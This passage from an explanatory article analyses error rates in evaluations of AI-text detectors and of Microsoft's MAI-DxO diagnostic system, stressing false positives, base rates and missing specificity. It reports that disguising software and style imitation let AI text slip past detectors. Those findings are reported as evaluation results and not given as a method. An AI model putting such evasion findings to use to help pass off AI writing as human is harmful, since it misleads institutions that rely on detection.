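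|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 35% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 52% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 500 | 85% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 92% | 50% | 10% |

Even with the false positive rate capped at 1%, more than half of accusations would be false where AI writing is rare, though nearly all would be true where it is common. Isley and colleagues estimate that 56% of applicants to one master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay.

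The risk to an honest person also grows with the number of texts they write. Applicants to that programme submit five essays, so at a cap of 1% an honest applicant would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. A student who hands in 40 essays over a degree would have a 33% chance. These figures assume the errors are independent. If a detector reacts to a person's style, it will flag fewer people, but flag the same ones repeatedly.

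A detector can keep its false positive rate under a cap on average but exceed the cap for one group. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector, on academic texts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than other applicants. An institution would have to check its detector on its own students' writing.

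### When a student uses AI for light editing

Caps on false alarms cover only purely human text. Many people write a draft and ask a chatbot to tidy it up, and detectors often flag the result. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts after a language model made extremely minor edits, and GPTZero flagged 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested lightly edited scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged 64% of them.

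Whether these flags are false alarms depends on the institution's rules. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 honest students use a chatbot for editing, as their university allows. At a rate of 64%, Pangram would flag 1,280 of them, even if it wrongly flagged no more than 1% of purely human essays. Software that disguises AI text can also protect students who break the rules. In the same study of abstracts, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had been disguised this way. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram did much better against a different tool, missing at most 5% of the passages in any category.

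### Results on the models of 2026

Russell's readers judged text by models from 2024, and Jabarian and Imas used models from 2025. Reader 3 failed on o1-pro, so people's results may not carry over to newer models. A detector's threshold can also go out of date. Because it depends only on human texts, a new AI model doesn't cause more false accusations, but it can write text that scores below the threshold.

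Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors in June 2026 on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and OriginalityAI flagged 19. All three caught at least 99% of the text the models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. For scientific writing, the miss rates rose to between 24% and 29%.

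Ordinary chatbots can also detect AI-written text. In Russell's study, GPT-4o with a guide to the clues the readers used caught 78% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of human ones. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave newer models a simple prompt and no examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but a difference of one false flag doesn't favour Pangram much and is too small to rank the two.

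Neither Epoch AI nor Desai and colleagues had people judge the same texts as the software, so the finding that a panel of experienced readers matches the best software still rests on models from 2024.

The low error rates were also measured mostly on older human writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles, a rate about 50 times higher. Desai and colleagues counted those articles as human because Pangram classified them that way, and some may be AI-written. If all of them are human, a newspaper that relied on Carbon would make about 50 false accusations for every 10,000 human-written articles.

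## Microsoft's diagnostic system: accuracy against cost, with no healthy patients

Microsoft's best-known test of AI diagnosis includes only seriously ill patients, so it has no equivalent of the human writing that lets researchers count false accusations in tests of AI-text detectors. The company used the test to evaluate MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which takes a language model through a diagnosis one step at a time. The journal *Science* published the results in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the researchers had claimed four times the doctors' accuracy at 20% lower cost.

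### Hard cases, one step at a time

Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive exercise. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it specifically. Each visit costs $300, and each test has a price from a large US health system's list. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the exact diagnosis.

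Participants often order tests that the original article doesn't mention. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which hinted that the participant was on the wrong track, so the researchers had it make up a result that fits the case instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses thought that 8 might be problematic and that none gave away the diagnosis. Microsoft's own doctors also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the grading model on 5, including 4 that they thought it had graded too strictly.

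MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, who rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, look for cheaper tests and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model started with a question about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

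### Five settings and 21 doctors

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO at five settings. It could answer from the opening summary alone, ask questions but order no tests, order tests within a budget, order tests without a budget, or run several panels and pick the best of their answers. Plotting accuracy against average cost gives a frontier that works much like an ROC curve, with spending in place of false alarms. Each doctor is a single point on the same plot. These are the main results from the preprint:

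| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

(The costs cover visits and tests. Running the AI itself adds about 15 cents per case.)

At its most expensive setting, the system is 85.5% accurate and costs 2.4 times as much as the doctors. It is cheaper than they are only when it has a budget, and its accuracy is then 79.9%. Someone has to choose between these two settings. For 1,000 patients like these, the more expensive one would produce 56 more correct diagnoses and cost $4.8 million more, or about $85,500 per extra diagnosis.

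The cheaper of these settings, MAI-DxO with a budget, dominates more doctors than just the average one. The most accurate doctor got 41% of cases right, and Nori and colleagues report that GPT-4o beat that doctor on both accuracy and cost. The doctor must therefore have spent more than GPT-4o's $2,745 per case, and MAI-DxO with a budget got nearly twice as many cases right for less. No doctor scored higher than 41%, so this setting dominates every doctor who spent at least $2,396 per case. For doctors who spent less, the comparison depends on the cheaper settings, and the researchers say that the frontier is better than the doctors at every cost. Averaging made a big difference for the dermatologists, but the gap here is too wide for it to matter.

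The AI's figures cover all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 most recent, which the researchers had kept aside until they finished designing the system. On those 56, MAI-DxO without a budget was right 83.9% of the time, so its accuracy held up on unseen cases. Its average cost was $5,084, 72% more than the doctors'. When it made its requests one at a time, as the doctors did, it was just as accurate and cost $3,991.

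### What the limits did to the doctors' scores

The doctors in the preprint study were 17 primary care physicians and 4 hospital generalists from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because they could have found the answers in the original articles, which are online. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the study for removing the complexity of real practice and not letting doctors use their textbooks.

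In the *Science* paper, doctors barred from using reference materials got 22% of the published cases right, and doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. MAI-DxO got 83%, which is 3.8 times the first score and 2.3 times the second. Access to reference materials narrowed the gap between the doctors and the AI from about 61 percentage points to 47. If some doctors found the published cases online, the 36% is too high and the AI's real lead would be larger.

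The other limit was the choice of generalists. In a hospital, specialists or teams of doctors would usually handle such cases, and Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that neither took part. A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. That may be the right decision, but the test can't record it, so the doctor has to guess or score nothing. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. For a remote clinic with no specialists, the generalist is the relevant comparison, and the evidence for the AI's advantage on hard cases is strong in that setting.

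Much of that advantage comes from the underlying model. Сизов reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the published cases right at about $8,400 each, and that MAI-DxO raised this by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000. The remaining cost, about $5,400, is still well above the $2,963 that the doctors in the preprint spent. MAI-DxO helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its accuracy from 72% to almost 87%.

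GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases, so some of them may have been in its training data. The preprint addressed this problem by checking the results on recent cases, most of them published after the models' training ended. But memorised cases would also have helped GPT-5.5 on its own, and it did worse than GPT-5.

### Two systems that tie on sick patients

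Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presents diagnostic accuracy and resource expenditure as the two key dimensions of performance. Neither shows how often the system finds a disease in someone who doesn't have one. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they "could not measure false positive rates" because none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. They also say they don't know whether the gains extend to everyday illnesses.

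Accuracy on this test is a form of sensitivity, and the test doesn't measure specificity. Suppose two systems both name the right disease in 80% of the test cases. They then each see the same 1,000 people at a general clinic, 10 of whom have a serious disease, and both catch 8 of the 10. But System A wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 2% of the other patients, and System B in 30%.

| Per 1,000 clinic patients | System A | System B |
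|---|---|---|
| Serious diseases correctly named | 8 | 8 |
| Other patients wrongly given a serious diagnosis | 20 | 297 |
| Share of serious diagnoses that are right | 29% | 3% |

Microsoft's test would score these systems as equal, although no clinic could use System B. System B might name a serious disease that fits the symptoms whenever it is in doubt. The test would not penalize this, because the right answer is never a harmless explanation. Generalists may instead favor harmless explanations, since most of their own patients have something minor. That habit would have lowered their scores here, though it serves them well at work.

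The missing false positive rate could determine whether the AI is better than a doctor in that clinic. If the published accuracies of 83.2% for the AI and 36.1% for doctors applied to the clinic's 10 seriously ill patients, the AI would find about 4.7 more of them than the doctor. If the AI's false positive rate were 1 point higher than the doctor's, there would be about 2 extra false alarms for each extra disease found, which most people would accept. If it were 10 points higher, there would be about 21. Ordinary serious illness is easier to recognise than the journal's cases, so the doctor would probably miss fewer patients than this assumes. Each extra disease the AI found would then come with more false alarms.

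The costs also come only from sick patients. If a doctor resolved each of the other 990 patients' complaints in a single $300 visit, the total would be about $300,000. At the system's test average of $2,396 per patient, it would be about $2.4 million. MAI-DxO might well stop early when a patient seems healthy, but a test without healthy patients can't show whether it does.

The test results also mislead participants less often than real ones would, because the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it makes up a missing result. In one transcript in the preprint, MAI-DxO suspected a rare disease and ordered a biopsy that the original article hadn't reported, and the gatekeeper invented a result that matched the suspicion. In practice, laboratories usually set the normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person who has seven unrelated blood tests, about as many tests as the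 doctors ordered per case, has a 30% chance of at least one abnormal result by chance alone. A system that follows up every such result would raise both costs and false alarms.

The *Science* paper added a second set of cases, 325 records of emergency department admissions. MAI-DxO got 80.3% of these right and generalists 46.8%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The AI's lead shrank from 47 points on the puzzle cases to about 34 on these records, which suggests that puzzle cases exaggerate its advantage over doctors in more ordinary work. Сизов also reports that MAI-DxO did little better on these records than the same models working alone. But the records include only patients admitted to hospital, so they leave out people who went home with a muscle strain or a viral infection.

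The claim is therefore strongest for a second opinion on patients who are clearly very ill but still undiagnosed. Doctors have already screened out healthy people from that group, so false alarms like those in the table matter less. Even for these patients, the test is somewhat too easy, because it includes only patients who were eventually diagnosed.

Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center plan a study in Boston that will compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with doctors', as Сизов describes. Consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, which includes doctors deciding who can safely go home. If the researchers follow those patients afterwards, they can count how many MAI-DxO would have sent for unnecessary tests or treatment, which the simulation can't measure.

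### One answer per patient

When diagnosing, a language model usually gives one answer per patient and no score, as a doctor does. Answers to a yes-or-no question produce one operating point, but when the model can name any disease, its answers usually produce only a percentage correct. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Each wrong answer misses one disease and may raise a false alarm about another, and the percentage doesn't show which error did more harm.

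A test that includes only patients with the disease can also make a readiness to diagnose it look like skill. The review *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* describes an experiment in which Yu and colleagues showed chatbots photographs of 128 patients with oral lichen planus, an inflammation of the lining of the mouth. ChatGPT-4o recognised 59% of the cases, and 77% after the researchers gave it a description of the disease. Claude Opus went from 15% to 50%. The description may have taught the models what to look for, or only made them readier to answer "lichen planus". Every patient had the disease, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%, and the review notes that specificity was "not estimable".

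Researchers can measure a language model at more than one error tradeoff by asking how confident it is, letting it decline to answer, or asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up. MAI-DxO keeps a probability for each of its three leading diagnoses and commits to one only when its certainty passes a threshold. Nori and colleagues varied the budget but not that threshold. Varying the threshold would show how many mistakes the system avoids by leaving its least certain cases to someone else.

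Here is an invented example with 100 hard cases, in which both the doctor and the AI may refer a patient to a specialist:

| | Right | Wrong | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| AI, always answering | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| AI, answering only when at least 70% confident | 68 | 7 | 25 |

The AI that always answers makes 22 more correct diagnoses than the doctor and 8 more wrong ones, so choosing between them depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. With the confidence threshold, the AI makes more correct diagnoses than the doctor and fewer wrong ones. On Microsoft's test, the doctor would score 60% and the AI that always answers would score 82%, and the doctor would get no credit for the 30 referrals. Two AI systems could also both score 82% even if one referred the remaining 18 patients and the other confidently gave all 18 the wrong treatment.

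This works only if the model's confidence is higher when it is right. A language model that is 95% confident in every diagnosis would offer almost no useful thresholds, much like GPTZero. Researchers would have to check its confidence on patients with and without serious disease, since a model's confidence can match its accuracy on journal puzzles and still be far too high when it diagnoses a healthy person with a disease.
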